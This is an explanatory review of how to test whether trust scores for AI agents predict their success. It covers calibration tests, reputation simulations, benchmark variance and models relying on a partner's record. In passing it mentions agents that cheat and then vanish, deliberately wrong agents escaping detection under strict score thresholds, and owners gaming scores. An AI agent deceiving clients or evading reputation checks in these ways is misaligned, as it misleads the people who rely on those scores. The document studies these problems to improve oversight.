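Providers could keep their formulas private and still make their scores comparable by showing how well the scores predict agents' success. To test this, a provider saves every agent's score on one date, using only earlier evidence. Over the next three months, somebody who can't see the scores judges the agents' jobs. The provider then groups the agents by score and compares each group's average score with its success rate. If agents scoring about 0.9 succeed about 90% of the time, the score is calibrated at that level.

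Suppose agents with scores between 0.9 and 1 have an average score of 0.95 but succeed in only 88% of their later jobs. A client who took 0.95 as the probability of success would accept jobs where the loss from a failure is up to 19 times the gain from a success. At 88%, the limit is about 7 times the gain. A client who knew the 88% figure from testing could keep using the score and treat 0.95 as 0.88.

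A score can be calibrated without helping anybody choose between agents, as when every agent scores 0.85 and the average success rate is 85%. The test should therefore also report whether higher-scoring agents did better. It needs plenty of jobs, since measuring a success rate of about 95% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 independent ones. If high scorers get harder work, the test has to compare agents within each kind of job. Agents that disappear during the three months must stay in the results, because leaving out those that cheated and left would make the results look better than they should.

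The hardest problem with using a score to decide who gets work is that low-scoring agents then produce few results, so nobody learns whether they deserved their scores. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) by simulating Cairn, their system for letting agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Some simulated agents always gave wrong answers. The F1 score for detecting them, which is 1 when a system catches every bad agent without false alarms, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to score. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above fixed minimums for score and confidence, because the bad agents no longer got the jobs that would have exposed them. A client that sets a strict threshold should therefore keep sending a few cheap jobs to agents below it.

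The same simulation comes closest to testing whether scores match agents' true success rates. For agents that answered correctly only some of the time, final scores were within 0.017 of the true rates on average. However, the raters of these agents were truthful and the success rates were fixed, so the simulation left out most of what makes real scores unreliable. The match also depends on how often agents are rated, because Cairn halves the weight of old evidence every three days and pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. With its standard settings, an agent that never fails would level off at about 0.72 with one full-weight rating a day and 0.95 with ten.

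Chard and colleagues also had a language model judge three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agents' average marks had almost no correlation with karma, the network's measure of reputation (r = 0.02). This is good evidence that karma doesn't measure what the judge's marks measure. It doesn't show whether either number predicts an agent's next comment, which the study could have tested on a small scale by scoring two comments and predicting the third.

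Part of an agent's behaviour may be hard to predict from any record. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks, five times each. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks had scores in more than one band across the five runs. One result is therefore an unreliable guide to the next attempt at the same task. An average over many tasks can be much steadier, so this variation limits predictions about single jobs more than predictions of a success rate.

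*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) suggests ranking agents on benchmarks by their average result minus penalties for inconsistency, with weights chosen so that the ranking best predicts results on held-out data. It calls this "a proposal, not a finalized scoring rule" and leaves testing it to a later study.

*Trust Between AI Agents* tested how language models use a partner's record. In its game, a team escapes when a member submits the right four-part password, and a random member dies in each round when nobody tries a password. With a partner that was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

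The effect of one early failure varied more across models than the paper's summary suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did with a stranger, but Claude Opus 4.6 kept about three-quarters of its reduction in checking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of it. Models also differed in which partners they checked. After the failure, GPT-5.1 made 48% of its checks on the partner that had failed, up from 7%, while the two Claude models continued to spread their checks over the whole team.

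Too much checking reduced survival. In the games where the partner sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Delay carries a heavy penalty in the game, so this doesn't show that less checking is better where mistakes do more harm than waiting. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and each condition had only 5 to 10 runs. The partner followed a script, so its record was informative by design. The experiment shows that some models respond sensibly to a good record, but it doesn't show whether real agents' records are informative enough to justify that response.

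Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a trust score that relying parties use. The nearest example with real data is Wang and Singh's prediction of ratings for five Amazon sellers, who were human and nearly all good. Sato describes scores as evidence of behaviour, not guarantees, and recommends separate records for agents that do different types of work, but offers no data on how well the scores predict.

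A client can run the test on its own jobs by saving each agent's score when it hires the agent and recording the result afterwards. With 200 independent jobs by agents scoring around 0.95, the measured success rate would be accurate to about 3 percentage points. This is enough to notice if the true rate is 0.88, but not to tell 0.95 from 0.97. The client would also have to repeat the test from time to time, because owners who learn that a high score brings in work will start to aim for one.
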